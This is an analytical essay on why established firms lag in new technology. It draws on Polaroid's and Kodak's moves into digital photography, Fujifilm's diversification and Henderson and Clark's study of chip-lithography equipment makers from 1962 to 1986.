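Low margins on digital cameras were also a poor reason to stay out of the market if film sales were going to fall anyway. Suppose Polaroid keeps $60 of every $100 spent on its instant film and $15 of every $100 spent on its digital cameras. Selling a $100 camera loses Polaroid $45 if the customer would otherwise have spent the money on its film, but earns it an extra $15 if the customer would otherwise have bought a rival's digital camera. Comparing the $15 with the $60 made sense only while Polaroid could keep customers on film by not offering them a digital camera, and with forty rivals in the market in 1996 it no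 longer could. The $15 would still have had to cover development costs, so a company could understand all this and reasonably decide not to launch the camera.

Polaroid's expectation that people would keep wanting prints looks worse. Its 1984 report had called the print optional. Yet in a 1985 company chart, which Buse reproduces, every technology leads to a single box labelled "Instant Hard Copy". In 1990 an executive told shareholders that instantly available hard copy would remain at the core of the strategy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Not Yet A Pretty Picture*. A 1991 leaflet for shareholders correctly predicted that businesses would turn images into computer files, but its illustration still included a Polaroid print and a scanner. In *Polaroid into digital*, Buse suggests that the company perhaps placed too much hope in hard copy.

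In 2001, DiCamillo noted that customers had bought more than 11 million digital cameras the year before, yet only 2% of all printed images were digital. He took this to mean that printing was too slow and expensive, and that a better printer would find a huge market. The figures could also have meant that people were happy to look at their pictures on a screen, but he chose the explanation that preserved Polaroid's business model.

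Even so, selling printing supplies was a reasonable idea. Home printers use up ink much as instant cameras use up film, and the home printer business was booming in the 1990s. According to a report in the Taipei Times (2001), Polaroid stayed out of that business and put its money into Helios, a hospital printer. A manager who believed that profit came from refills could have decided to sell ink. The belief narrowed the company's choices, but it does not explain why Polaroid chose a hospital printer over a household one.

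Another old assumption, that digital pictures had to match the quality of film, may have delayed the camera itself. Buse finds that Polaroid's laboratories were never satisfied with the resolution of their digital prototypes. The company was proud of its film but sensitive about its quality, because many photographers thought instant pictures inferior, and it hesitated to sell anything that fell short of film. Its competitors were less hesitant. Garfinkel, reviewing digital cameras for a newspaper in 1996, found that Apple's early QuickTake often took blurry pictures with rainbow-coloured edges, but judged them good enough for home use or a web page. Some customers at the time wanted digital cameras for things film did badly.

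### The bankruptcy as evidence

Polaroid filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2001. In an essay that misdates the filing to November, Gavetti writes that the company failed because its managers refused to adapt their beliefs. The original study, by Tripsas and Gavetti, could not have shown this because it came out in 2000. They were trying to explain Polaroid's slow and unprofitable move into digital imaging.

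Debt also contributed to the collapse. Polaroid had borrowed heavily in 1988 and 1989 to fight off a takeover by the investment group Shamrock Holdings, and it never got out of debt. When it filed for bankruptcy, it listed debts of $948.4 million, including $360 million in bank loans due the following month. Ulysses Yannas, an analyst who had followed the company for decades, told CNNmoney he was convinced it could still run at a profit (*Polaroid files Chapter 11*, 2001). With less debt, Polaroid might have shrunk slowly for years, even if its managers had held the same beliefs.

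Polaroid's old business model was also failing in instant photography. The company sold 13.1 million instant cameras in 2000, according to CBS News' *Polaroid Files For Chapter 11*, nearly four times as many as in 1988. Large rebates accounted for much of this increase, and buyers of the new cheap models used far less film than owners of older ones. Selling cameras very cheaply makes sense only if people then buy film. By 2001 management planned to run the film business for cash, as a firm with no profitable way forward would also do.

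In 1995 some shareholders worried that Polaroid was neglecting its profitable instant film for unproven technology. They had a point, since Helios lost so much money. In hindsight, neglecting the digital camera looks like the obvious mistake. But if Polaroid had put the Helios money into digital cameras and gone bankrupt in a price war with Sony, a historian could use the same documents to argue that its managers had abandoned a sound business for a fashionable one.

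The two signs most often mentioned in accounts of Polaroid do little to distinguish adaptation lag from reasoned delay in its case. Managers saw the change coming, which fits either explanation. The company spent heavily, which rules out a general decision to wait for digital imaging to mature, but not a decision to hold back the camera in particular. Nobody has compared its return on research spending with that of entrants, but its engineers had a prototype good enough to suggest that the research itself was productive.

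People at Polaroid judged digital pictures against film and kept expecting demand for instant prints long after they had forecast that prints would be optional. Both are evidence of lag. The doubts about camera profits are different, because they proved largely correct. Judging how much each contributed to the delay would require internal documents from 1992 to 1996 that show why senior managers held the camera back and whether anyone had estimated what it would earn if film sales fell anyway.

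## Kodak and the decline of film

Eastman Kodak dominated amateur photography for about a century. Like Polaroid, it sold cameras cheaply and earned its profits on film. In 1975, Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer at Kodak, built the first portable digital camera. In the popular story, Kodak's managers shelved the camera to protect film and ignored digital photography until it ruined the company. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

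The part about Sasson's camera is mostly true. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports that senior managers saw several presentations of the camera, and that Kodak patented it but did not sell it. The managers doubted that people wanted to look at photographs on a television screen, and they thought the pictures were too coarse and the camera too expensive. They also worried about film. According to an earlier draft of the paper, Douglass Harvey, the head of Sasson's division, said "Yes, and I hope you will fail" when he let the work continue.

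Kodak probably lost little at the time by shelving the camera. It recorded 10,000 pixels, the dots that make up a digital image, while Kodak estimated in 1982 that a frame of its newest 35-millimetre film held the equivalent of about 18.5 million. Canon was the first company to sell an electronic still camera, in 1986, for $2,595. If outdated habits ruined Kodak, most of the harm must have come later.

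Several management scholars, including Kaplan and Henderson, have used Kodak as an example of inertia. In Vinokurova and Kapoor's summary of such accounts, the company underestimated the chance of technological change, invested too little in digital photography and failed to learn the skills it needed. Vinokurova and Kapoor thought nobody had checked these claims against Kodak's decisions over the whole period, so they set out to do it.

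They use "inertia" broadly to include outdated routines and beliefs as well as the replacement effect, which can give a firm a sound reason to wait. So when they conclude that there is only limited evidence of inertia at Kodak, they are arguing against both adaptation lag and one kind of reasoned delay.

### What Kodak did about digital photography

Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 people who had helped make decisions about digital technology at Kodak and had worked there for 24 years on average. They also read annual reports from 1958 to 2006, filings with the American stock market regulator from 1968 to 2012, executives' speeches and the employee newspaper. From these sources they listed 24 important decisions between 1972 and 2007: five leadership changes, ten product launches and nine corporate moves such as acquisitions.

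Their evidence shows that Kodak saw digital photography coming. In the 1950s the company worked on a camera for surveillance satellites that developed its film in orbit, scanned the pictures and sent them to Earth by radio. A 1978 forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s proved correct. From the early 1980s Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. In 1986 its engineers built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. It had about 1.3 million, nearly five times as many as the prototype camera Sony showed in 1981.

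Kodak also changed its leaders. In 1993 the board fired the chief executive, Kay Whitmore, and replaced him with George Fisher of the electronics company Motorola, the first outsider to run Kodak. Fisher set up a digital division and hired managers from Apple, IBM and Silicon Graphics. He expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year. Antonio Perez, who had joined from the printer maker Hewlett-Packard in 2003, became chief executive in 2005 and put his hopes in home printers.

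| Venture | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office copiers | Mid-1970s to 1997 | Good machines, but Kodak never matched Xerox's scale and sold the business |
| Sterling Drug, a pharmaceutical company | 1988 to 1994 | Kodak paid $5.1 billion, then sold it to concentrate on imaging |
| Digital cameras for professionals | From 1991 | Sold 974 in the first four years and had made no profit by 2002 |
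| Photo CD, which put film pictures on a disc | From 1992 | Few consumers wanted it |
| Digital cameras for consumers | From 1994 | First profit in late 2003; leading US market share in 2004 and 2005 |
| Advanced Photo System, a new film format | From 1996 | Kodak and its partners expected to sell 8 million cameras in 1997 and sold fewer than half that |
| Home inkjet printers | From 2007 | Kodak left the business after its bankruptcy |

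This is a lot of activity for a company supposedly paralysed by its past, but Vinokurova and Kapoor selected Kodak's decisions in a way that favours activity. They took most of them from chief executives' letters to shareholders, and counted a product if the chief executive featured it prominently and called it innovative, leading or revolutionary. Their list covers leadership changes, launches and corporate deals, so it leaves out products that managers held back and budgets they cut. It can therefore show that Kodak tried many things, but not how often it declined to try.

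Their evidence on Kodak's identity is weaker. They counted the words in the company's official description of its business, which hardly changed between 1971 and 1993 and then changed repeatedly. They take the later changes as signs that managers were searching for a new identity. But the wording changed partly because Kodak bought and sold divisions, and the stable years include most of the time Kodak had to prepare.

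### Copiers and the fear of cannibalisation

Some of what Vinokurova and Kapoor found does look like inertia, most clearly in the copier business. Kodak's machine used a microprocessor and was so good that David Kearns, later Xerox's chief executive, compared its effect on his company to an atomic bomb. But Xerox rented its machines to offices and charged by the copy, whereas Kodak was used to selling cheap products to shops. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor's earlier draft, Kodak's managers at first insisted on selling the copiers outright. They then limited production for fear of being left with expensive stock, and they never built the sales force needed to challenge Xerox.

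These managers kept selling the way they had learned to in photography, although copiers needed a different approach. They may also have had a sound reason to hesitate, since catching up with Xerox's national sales and service network would have been costly. Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that the case resembles inertia but see no clear causal link between copiers in the 1970s and Kodak's bankruptcy in 2012. That is fair about the copiers themselves, but if the same habit had shaped later decisions about cameras, the copier episode would matter as an early sign of it.

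Kodak's fear of cannibalising film was older than digital photography. In the 1950s C. E. K. Mees, who had founded the company's research laboratories, told colleagues working on copying that he hated to see them doing it, because it would help others to displace film. In 1985 The Wall Street Journal wrote that the same fear, along with uncertainty about the technology, marked Kodak's approach to digital consumer products. Yet in their table of evidence for and against inertia, Vinokurova and Kapoor list none for economic inertia, citing Kodak's continued investment in digital research. That investment does not rule out economic inertia, since Polaroid also funded digital research while it held back its digital camera.

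Several of Kodak's products combined digital technology with film, and some were meant to keep customers using film longer. Cineon, introduced in 1992, scanned cinema film into a computer for editing and then recorded the result back onto film. It helped preserve demand for cinema film, which made up 10–15% of the volume of Kodak's film factories and so helped cover their fixed costs. The Advanced Photo System was likewise an attempt to sell more film before digital cameras became competitive. This was a sensible way to earn money from film while digital cameras were poor and expensive, and it is better evidence of reasoned delay than of lag.

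The designers of Photo CD intended it for businesses that handled many pictures, such as estate agents and professional photographers. Kodak marketed it to consumers instead, because its consumer division was the largest and had the most money to spend on a launch. That choice came from Kodak's old structure, not from a forecast about film. Kodak offered the product to the customers it already knew, and they did not want it.

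### High expectations, uncertain timing and resilient film

If Kodak's managers saw the change coming and spent heavily on it, the failure must have another cause. Vinokurova and Kapoor point to the profits Kodak expected, uncertainty about digital photography, and the continued strength of film.

Film was so profitable that everything else Kodak tried, including copiers, drugs and digital cameras, looked disappointing by comparison. This made it hard to persist with any of them. Managers kept changing direction, and employees lost any clear sense of where the company was going.

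The uncertainty was mostly about timing. A forecast that digital photography would win some time in the 2000s was right, but a manager in 1992 could not use it to decide how many cameras to build for 1995. Early digital cameras cost too much, drained their batteries and produced files that home computers struggled to handle. In 1996 a home printer could take ten minutes to print one large colour photograph. Fisher recalled, "We thought that digital would come fast", and Kodak had to improvise when it did not. In this instance the company lost money by moving before its customers, the opposite of adaptation lag. Even after demand arrived, profit was slow to follow. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025) note in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, the published version of their study, that observers several times pushed back the date when they expected the digital business to make money.

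Film, meanwhile, kept selling. Vinokurova and Kapoor call this an "illusion of resilience", a term from earlier work by Ron Adner and Kapoor. An old technology can thrive because the new one still depends on improvements in other technologies, such as batteries, computers and printers. Once these improve, the old technology can collapse quickly.

The decline of film can be sudden. Suppose, for example, that people take 5% more photographs every year, and that the digital share starts at 1% and doubles annually.

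| Year | All photographs | Digital share | Photographs on film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 99 |
| 1 | 105 | 2% | 103 |
| 2 | 110 | 4% | 106 |
| 3 | 116 | 8% | 107 |
| 4 | 122 | 16% | 102 |
| 5 | 128 | 32% | 87 |
| 6 | 134 | 64% | 48 |

Film sales peak in year 3 and fall by more than half over the next three years. A manager who watched only film sales would notice nothing wrong until year 4, while one who watched the digital share would have a warning from the start, but only if the doubling was as regular as it is here. In reality, electronic cameras went on sale in the mid-1980s and the consumer market did not take off until the late 1990s, so someone who predicted rapid growth in 1988 would have been wrong for ten years. Worldwide sales of digital cameras first passed a million in 1999 and had caught up with film camera sales by 2002.

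The word "illusion" suggests that people were deceived, but Kodak's senior managers may not have been. They had forecast the end of film, and film's profits were real while they lasted. Stock market analysts who predicted steady demand for film for years were more clearly mistaken. Strong film sales made it harder for Kodak's managers to justify the digital losses to the board and their own staff, even if they knew the sales would not last.

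Vinokurova and Kapoor's list of causes has changed between versions, though uncertainty appears in every one. Their earlier draft listed ambiguous feedback, uncertain timing, the cost of switching business models, and luck. By bad luck they meant chiefly that Kodak's purchase of Sterling Drug set off a series of mergers among rival drug companies, which left Sterling's research small by comparison. The documents support their account of events well enough, but how much each cause contributed is the researchers' judgement.

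### Film as the standard for everything else

A profit standard can itself be a routine, so Kodak's high profit expectations may not be the alternative to inertia that Vinokurova and Kapoor take them to be. If managers learned what a good return was in the film business and kept demanding it from products that could never provide it, they were applying an old rule in new conditions. The habit went back to Kodak's founder, George Eastman, who boasted that the company had never started a new department without making it "pay for itself very quickly".

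A company that judges a new business by the profits of its old one may reject projects worth doing. Suppose film earns 30 cents a year on each dollar invested, and the company can borrow a dollar for 10 cents a year. A digital project that would earn 15 cents looks poor beside film but is still worth doing, because it earns more than the money costs. Rejecting it would make sense only if the company had to choose between the two and the same dollar would earn more in film. A film business whose factories already meet demand would earn little on another dollar, however profitable its past investments were.

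Kodak does not seem to have applied such a standard strictly. It paid for digital research through many years of losses, which a company that insisted on film's returns would not have done. It bought Sterling Drug knowing that drugs were less profitable than film, because they were still more profitable than consumer electronics. Managers also had a practical reason to worry about low margins, since Kodak's overheads had grown up around film and a television maker's margins could not cover them. Vinokurova and Kapoor find that comparisons with film influenced how managers judged digital projects until the late 1990s, so there was probably some lag, though not enough to stop the projects. Estimating the lag would require the financial appraisals that managers saw, to check whether they compared a digital proposal with film's average profit or with what the money could earn elsewhere.

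Kodak's way of judging picture quality is clearer evidence of an old standard. Vinokurova and Kapoor show from speeches of the time that its executives measured digital sensors against 35-millimetre film. When the company announced its new sensor in 1986, Wilbur Prezzano, a senior manager, pointed out that it still recorded only a fifteenth as much as a frame of film. Most people did not need pictures of that quality. About 80% of the film cameras in use in the 1980s had cost less than $50, and a digital camera with a little over 2 million pixels could match their pictures. Kodak's sensor already had more than half that many. The executives were judging snapshots by a professional's standard, as Polaroid's laboratories also seem to have done. But a better standard would not have made the camera affordable, since the first one to use the sensor cost at least $11,500.

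### Why leading in digital cameras paid so little

In a 2016 article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division from 1997 to 2003, argued that the company's main difficulty was that digital imaging removed what had protected its profits.

Colour film was extremely hard to make. Machines working in the dark coated a sheet 60 inches wide with up to 24 layers of chemicals while it moved at 300 feet a minute. Only Fujifilm of Japan and Agfa-Gevaert of Europe could do this well enough, and at a large enough scale, to challenge Kodak seriously. Digital cameras, by contrast, were assembled from parts that any good engineer could buy. Chip makers improved those parts for many markets at once, so decades of experience with film gave Kodak no advantage. Sony at least needed image sensors for its video business anyway.

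Shih's argument explains how Kodak could lead the American market in digital cameras and still earn so little from it. Its research was productive but did not bring enough profit, which fits the signs set out at the start for a firm with no good option in the new technology. Kodak was patient for about twenty years, which critics of incumbents often assume will improve low margins, but soon after its cameras began to make money, people started taking photographs with their phones. Its digital patents were a better source of income, because other camera makers had to pay to use them.

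Kodak also found it difficult to cut film production gradually, because it made film in large batches and film did not keep for ever. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film fell below the output of a single batch. Smaller batches cost more per roll, but dropping a type of film pushed its users towards digital cameras and spread the factory's costs over fewer types. Shops had benefited from film because each roll brought a customer in three times, to buy it, drop it off for developing and collect the prints. When that trade shrank, shops had little reason to keep buying Kodak's paper and chemicals rather than Fujifilm's.

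Shih defends Kodak's managers but concedes that they did not fully foresee what digital photography would do to printing. Their outdated belief about printing resembles those found at Polaroid, and it may have been expensive. Perez's printers cost about $50 more than competing models, but their ink cost half as much, so they suited only households that printed a lot. Industry forecasts of the time also predicted that people would print more of their digital pictures, so the belief did not come only from Kodak's own past. The printers used up cash while Kodak was also paying to close film factories, and the company ran short.

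Shih also says that his division was free of old practices, but he reports that some managers from the film business felt entitled to jobs in the new business or wanted to control how it sold its products, which caused internal conflict. In 2003 Kodak merged the consumer digital division with the professional and consumer film divisions. Nelson and Winter's account of routines as a truce would lead one to expect the conflict Shih describes.

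### How far to trust the witnesses

The people who ran Kodak have an obvious interest in the view that nobody could have saved it. Shih ran the digital division and naturally thinks the criticism of it is overblown. He also joined only in 1997. Stephen Waybright, who worked on digital imaging at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, replied to the article on MIT Sloan Management Review's website and pointed to the years before Shih arrived. Another reader thought the worst damage came after Shih left, when cameras became part of phones. Each may be right about a different period.

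Vinokurova and Kapoor checked what people told them against documents. But many of their interviewees had spent their careers on digital products, and few had run the consumer film business, where resistance to digital was most likely. They interviewed only one of the six chief executives who led Kodak between 1972 and its bankruptcy, Fisher. Interviewees also supplied some of the documents, and people are probably more likely to keep forecasts that came true.

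Executives write letters to shareholders to reassure investors, so a letter that calls a digital product revolutionary is poor evidence of how much the company was willing to risk on it. According to Shih, Kodak's management avoided discussing the decline of film in public, because shops that expected film to disappear would give it less shelf space. If so, the letters cannot show what managers believed about film.

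Critics know in hindsight that digital cameras replaced film, and roughly when, so every earlier year of film sales looks wasted to them. In their earlier draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor write that it is still unclear whether Kodak could have survived the transition, or how. The facts about Kodak's products, sales and losses depend least on memory, and they are enough to refute the story that Kodak ignored digital photography. They are much weaker evidence of why managers hesitated at particular moments, and interviews are often the only source for that.

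### Fujifilm and the return to chemicals

Fujifilm also made film and faced the same collapse in demand, but it survived. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, it spent a similar share of its sales on research as Kodak did, so low research spending alone does not explain Kodak's trouble. The two firms may, however, have spent the money on different projects. Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemistry to move into drugs and cosmetics, and Shih credits it with successfully applying its skills in chemistry and coating to other materials.

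Digital cameras replaced film but kept much of the rest of the camera, including the lens and the mechanism that moves it. Mongelli, Rullani and Stea's *Coping with a Radical Technological Change* gives some support to the idea that old knowledge kept its value. It examined patents from 155 photography firms during the move to digital and found that inventions drawing on other photographic knowledge received more citations from later patents than those built only on digital technology. However, citations measure influence on other inventors rather than profit, so a firm with much-cited patents can still go bankrupt.

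Kodak had tried something like Fujifilm's route. It bought Sterling Drug partly in the hope of finding medical uses for the 500,000 chemical compounds it had on record from its work in photography. In 1989 the analyst Peter Enderlin thought the purchase might do very well but could take ten years, longer than investors would wait. By 1993 Kodak had $9.5 billion of debt. The following year Fisher sold Sterling, which Kodak had owned for six years, along with other businesses, to pay off most of the debt and concentrate on imaging. Kodak also separated from Eastman Chemical, which later became a major chemicals company.

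An outsider with a background in electronics led Kodak out of drugs and chemicals and deeper into photography a few years before film collapsed. This looks more like a reasoned choice, made under pressure from debt, that turned out badly than the result of habits formed in the film business. Kodak also reversed direction often. It split its photographic and information businesses into 17 units in 1984 and regrouped them a few years later. Hannan and Freeman's warning that reorganising is dangerous may fit Kodak better than their account of firms that change too slowly.

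Fujifilm's survival suggests that a large film maker could find profitable business, but mostly outside cameras. It does not prove that Kodak could have done the same. Kodak was much larger, with more than 145,000 employees in the 1980s against a peak of 81,000 at Fujifilm, and so had more to replace. A single survivor is also weak evidence of the odds, since other film makers might have taken the same route and failed.

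Kodak came out of bankruptcy in 2013 as a much smaller company and now depends increasingly on chemistry. Kodak (2026) reported revenue of $276 million and a net profit of $21 million for the third quarter of 2026. Commercial printing was still the largest business, but its revenue fell by 7%. Revenue from advanced materials and chemicals rose by 21% to $99 million, and the division supplied about two-thirds of operating earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Webull's *Eastman Kodak Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* lists film, pharmaceuticals and battery coating among the areas where the company is investing. Kodak still makes film, and in April 2026 it announced a new colour film for cinema cameras. The recovery is modest, since Kodak's operations only broke even in cash over the first nine months of the year, and it repaid $101 million of loans largely with money left over from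 its pension plan.

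## Chip-making equipment: a study of design projects from 1962 to 1986

The histories of Polaroid and Kodak show managers' decisions more clearly than engineers' work. Rebecca Henderson's study of firms that make machines for printing circuits onto silicon shows more of the engineers' work because it covers every development project in the industry over 24 years. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) uses the study to explain why experienced firms can fail at a change that looks minor.

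The study starts from two older cases. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, rivals brought out smaller and more reliable copiers that needed little new science, yet Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in the meantime. RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s from parts the company knew well, but RCA saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony used such radios to enter the American market. RCA had great difficulty matching them, even though Sony made them for many years with technology licensed from RCA.

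RCA's first refusal may have been a reasonable judgement about a poor product, but its later trouble copying a radio based on its own technology is harder to explain as a reasoned choice.

### Parts and the links between them

Henderson and Clark treat a product as a set of components, each a physically separate part with its own function. A room fan has a blade, a motor, a guard, controls and a housing. Each component is based on a core idea, such as using an electric motor to turn the blade. To design a fan, a firm needs to know how each part works (component knowledge) and how the parts work together (architectural knowledge).

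An innovation can change the core ideas, the links between parts, both or neither. All the examples in the table except the telephone are for a firm that makes large ceiling fans.

| | Links stay the same | Links change |
|---|---|---|
| **Core ideas stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Core ideas change** | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning |

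The portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as the ceiling fan. But the motor, once hidden and insulated to keep it quiet, now sits in the room next to the blade. The designers have to work out again how motor size, blade size and housing weight affect one another. Architectural innovations often begin like this, with a simple change such as the size of a part. Henderson and Clark regard the differences between the four kinds of innovation as matters of degree, so an innovation may fall between two of them.

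Tushman and Anderson had distinguished changes that build on a firm's skills from changes that make them useless. An architectural innovation builds on some skills and makes others useless. The fan maker still needs what it knows about motors, but some of what it knows about fitting a motor into a fan is now wrong.

Firms stop noticing their architectural knowledge because they can go for long periods without needing to think about it. Early cars ran on petrol, steam or electricity, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once carmakers had settled on a petrol engine that drove the wheels through a transmission, engineers stopped reconsidering that choice with every new model and concentrated on improving the parts. Henderson and Clark call such a settled version a dominant design. After one appears, a firm gains little from studying other arrangements, and its knowledge of the existing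 one becomes part of its working habits.

Some of that knowledge is preserved in which engineers talk to each other. A fan maker's motor and blade engineers report to the same supervisor and meet every week because their parts affect each other. Henderson and Clark call these connections communication channels. Engineers also learn which information to ignore, a habit Henderson and Clark call an information filter. Those who design the controls, for example, may need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of. When a familiar problem comes up, engineers rely on problem-solving strategies, starting with whatever solved it last time. If a fan is too noisy, they look at how the motor and housing interact.

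A firm's need for new knowledge is obvious when an innovation is radical, but less so when it is architectural, because the parts look familiar. The motor and blade engineers go on meeting every week and may not realise that they are discussing the wrong things until the new fan fails. In the 1970s one carmaker used its normal methods to design an engine cover in a new, thinner kind of steel. In tests, the cover shook with the engine's vibrations. Its engineers found that the old methods worked well with ordinary steel, although nobody knew quite why.

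Even after an incumbent notices the problem, it has to learn how the new design fits together and find out which of its own habits still work. Replacing them all is expensive and disruptive, so it may be tempted to adjust a few and hope they are the right ones. An entrant also has to learn the new design, but it can organise its engineers around that design from the start.

### How the machines changed

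A chip maker prints circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist and shines light onto it through a patterned mask. The light changes the resist so that the exposed parts can be stripped away, and the pattern that remains shows where to add or remove material. In the 1980s chip makers repeated this up to twenty times for one chip, and each layer had to line up with the one beneath.

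An aligner is the machine that positions the mask over the wafer, holds both in place and exposes the resist. A better aligner prints smaller features, spoils fewer wafers or handles more of them per hour.

The first commercial machines were contact aligners, which hold the mask against the wafer. *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, published in Solid State Technology, describes contact printing as the simplest method that equipment firms have sold. The design had changed four times by 1986, and Henderson and Clark classify all four changes as architectural.

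| New machine | What changed | What engineers now had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity aligner | A small gap separated the mask from the wafer | How the mechanism that set the gap worked with the rest of the machine |
| Scanning projection aligner | Curved mirrors projected the pattern and scanned it across the wafer | How the optics worked with the other parts |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projected the pattern onto one small area of the wafer at a time | How the lens suited the light source, and how the moving stage worked with the alignment system |
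| Second-generation stepper | The lens was larger, and the machine aligned itself again at each area | How the lens and the mechanical system together controlled distortion |

All these machines used light, a mask, an alignment system and a mechanical system to hold things still. Much of what a firm had learned from one generation therefore applied to the next, but the leading firm changed each time. The next table shows each firm's share of total inflation-adjusted sales of each kind of machine up to 1986.

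| Firm | Contact | Proximity | Scanning | First stepper | Second stepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobilt | 44% | – | under 1% | – | – |
| Kasper | 17% | 8% | – | 7% | – |
| Canon | – | 67% | 21% | 9% | – |
| Perkin-Elmer | – | – | 78% | 10% | under 1% |
| GCA | – | – | – | 55% | 12% |
| Nikon | – | – | – | – | 70% |

Second-generation steppers were still new in 1986, so the last column could have changed a lot afterwards. Henderson and Clark also slightly overstate the case when they write that each change gave a new entrant the lead in the whole industry. Canon led in proximity aligners, but these became common only in the late 1970s, after scanning machines had made Perkin-Elmer the largest firm.

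Henderson and Clark report that, in nearly every case, the established firms invested heavily in the next generation of equipment but had very little success with it.

### How the researchers collected their evidence

Henderson spent two years on the fieldwork. She collected data on the research costs and sales of every product developed between 1962, when work began on the first commercial aligner, and 1986. She then contacted at least one member of each development team. Between March 1987 and May 1988 she interviewed more than a hundred people, including, where possible, the senior designer of each project and a senior marketing executive from each firm. Most interviews lasted about two hours, and she checked what she was told against company records when she could. She also sent a short history of each firm to everyone she had interviewed about it and discussed any mistakes by telephone.

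Because the study covers every project, its data include products that sold badly and entrants that failed. This is a large advantage over company histories, which tend to be about famous failures and the rivals that beat them.

### Kasper's gap and Canon's "copy"

Kasper Instruments was founded in 1968 and had several highly skilled designers. In five years they reduced the smallest feature its contact aligners could print from 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to 5. By 1973 the firm was small but profitable, with about half the market.

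Pressing a mask against a wafer can damage the mask and dirty the wafer. In 1973 Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also work with a gap between the two, which is called proximity printing. Nearly half of the machines it sold from 1974 onwards had this feature, but customers rarely used it. Kasper's sales declined steadily, and it left the industry in 1981. Chip makers widely adopted proximity printing only after Canon launched its own machine.

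Both firms' machines had a mechanism for setting the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, this mechanism separates the two only while the operator lines them up. The mask and wafer touch during exposure, which keeps them parallel, so a slightly inaccurate mechanism does little harm. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask parallel to the wafer and at exactly the right height during exposure.

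The gap between the mask and the wafer had to be set precisely because light spreads out after it passes through the mask. The smallest line that will print is roughly the square root of the light's wavelength times the gap. With a wavelength of 0.4 microns, a gap of 10 microns allows lines of about 2 microns, and a gap of 40 allows lines of about 4. If the gap is 10 microns at one edge of a 75-millimetre wafer and 40 at the other, the mask is tilted by only about a fortieth of a degree, but a pattern that is sharp on one side will be blurred on the other.

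The mechanism's accuracy in holding the gap depended as much on the surrounding parts as on its own design. Kasper therefore needed a better mechanism and a better understanding of how the rest of the machine affected it. Instead, the company treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of its product line and modified the old mechanism only slightly.

Customers complained that the machine was inaccurate. The misalignment they saw could come from a faulty gap or from distortion of the wafer during the customer's other manufacturing steps. Kasper blamed the customers' processing for many of the faults because it believed that processing had caused most of the trouble with its contact aligners. It was sure its gap mechanism was good enough and spent very little time improving it.

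Suppose processing caused 90% of faults on the contact aligner but only 40% on the new one. An engineer who always blamed processing would have gone from being right 90% of the time to being right 40% of the time. Further complaints would not have corrected the mistake, because the engineer would have blamed processing for those too. A firm that explains away all contrary evidence may never catch up, whereas one that revises its estimates slowly eventually will.

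When Canon's machine appeared, a team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. They judged it by the standards they had developed for contact aligners. The gap mechanism was unimportant by those standards, and the team did not notice what was new in Canon's redesign of it.

Reasoned delay does not fit this case well. Kasper launched its machine before Canon did, so it was not waiting for the market to develop or protecting its contact aligners. In Henderson and Clark's account, Kasper also did not believe there was a fault to correct. If it had known about the fault and decided that a better mechanism would cost too much, that would have been a reasoned choice.

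### Perkin-Elmer's forecast and GCA's departments

Perkin-Elmer led the industry with scanning machines in the late 1970s and lost that lead to steppers in the early 1980s. Its engineers had compared the two technologies and accurately forecast the progress of the individual parts, but they missed the combined effect of several advances. Better lenses and better resists together gave the stepper a decisive advantage that nobody could have found by examining each part alone.

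GCA, which had overtaken Perkin-Elmer, later lost to Nikon. Like Kasper, it at first called its rival's machine a copy. Even after it recognised the threat, it could not build a competitive stepper. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and contacts between departments followed the design of the first-generation stepper. Its specialists could improve their own components as far as possible. But Nikon had changed how the optical system worked with the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA had the job of understanding such connections.

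GCA is the clearest example of how routines can hold back a firm that already knows it must change. Ordering every department to try harder would not alone have filled the gaps between departments. A reorganisation might have helped, but GCA's managers would first have had to work out which engineers now needed to talk to each other, which was part of what they did not understand.

Henderson offers another possible explanation in a later paper on the same industry. Nikon and Canon were large companies with long experience in optics, and in the 1980s they made a series of breakthroughs in lens design that took years to reach their Western rivals. If Nikon won mainly because it had better lenses, GCA lacked component knowledge, and its outdated architectural knowledge mattered less. Both weaknesses probably contributed, because a larger lens was one of the main changes in the second-generation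 stepper, and the machine also had to be designed to use it well.

### Spending and results measured separately

Henderson tested the argument statistically in a 1993 paper, using project data from the same industry. Economic theories of incentives and theories about routines both tend to predict that the entrant will win when a new technology would make the old one obsolete, so an entrant's success does not show which explanation is right.

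According to AcaWiki's summary, Henderson separated the two explanations by distinguishing two ways an innovation can be radical. It is economically radical if it makes the old product uncompetitive, and organisationally radical if it makes existing knowledge less useful. All the innovations she studied were economically incremental, so incumbents should have had good reason to invest in them, but some were organisationally radical. If outdated knowledge held incumbents back, their organisationally radical projects should have had poor results.

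Henderson (1993) found support for both theories. Incumbents invested more than entrants in incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. But when they tried to exploit radical innovation, their research was less productive than the entrants' by a statistically significant, though not necessarily large, margin. The market shares suggest that the commercial effects were large. Perkin-Elmer went from 78% of scanning aligners to 10% of first-generation steppers, and GCA went from 55% of first-generation steppers to 12% of the second generation. These falls also reflect how much each firm spent and everything else that affected its sales, so they don't measure the productivity gap.

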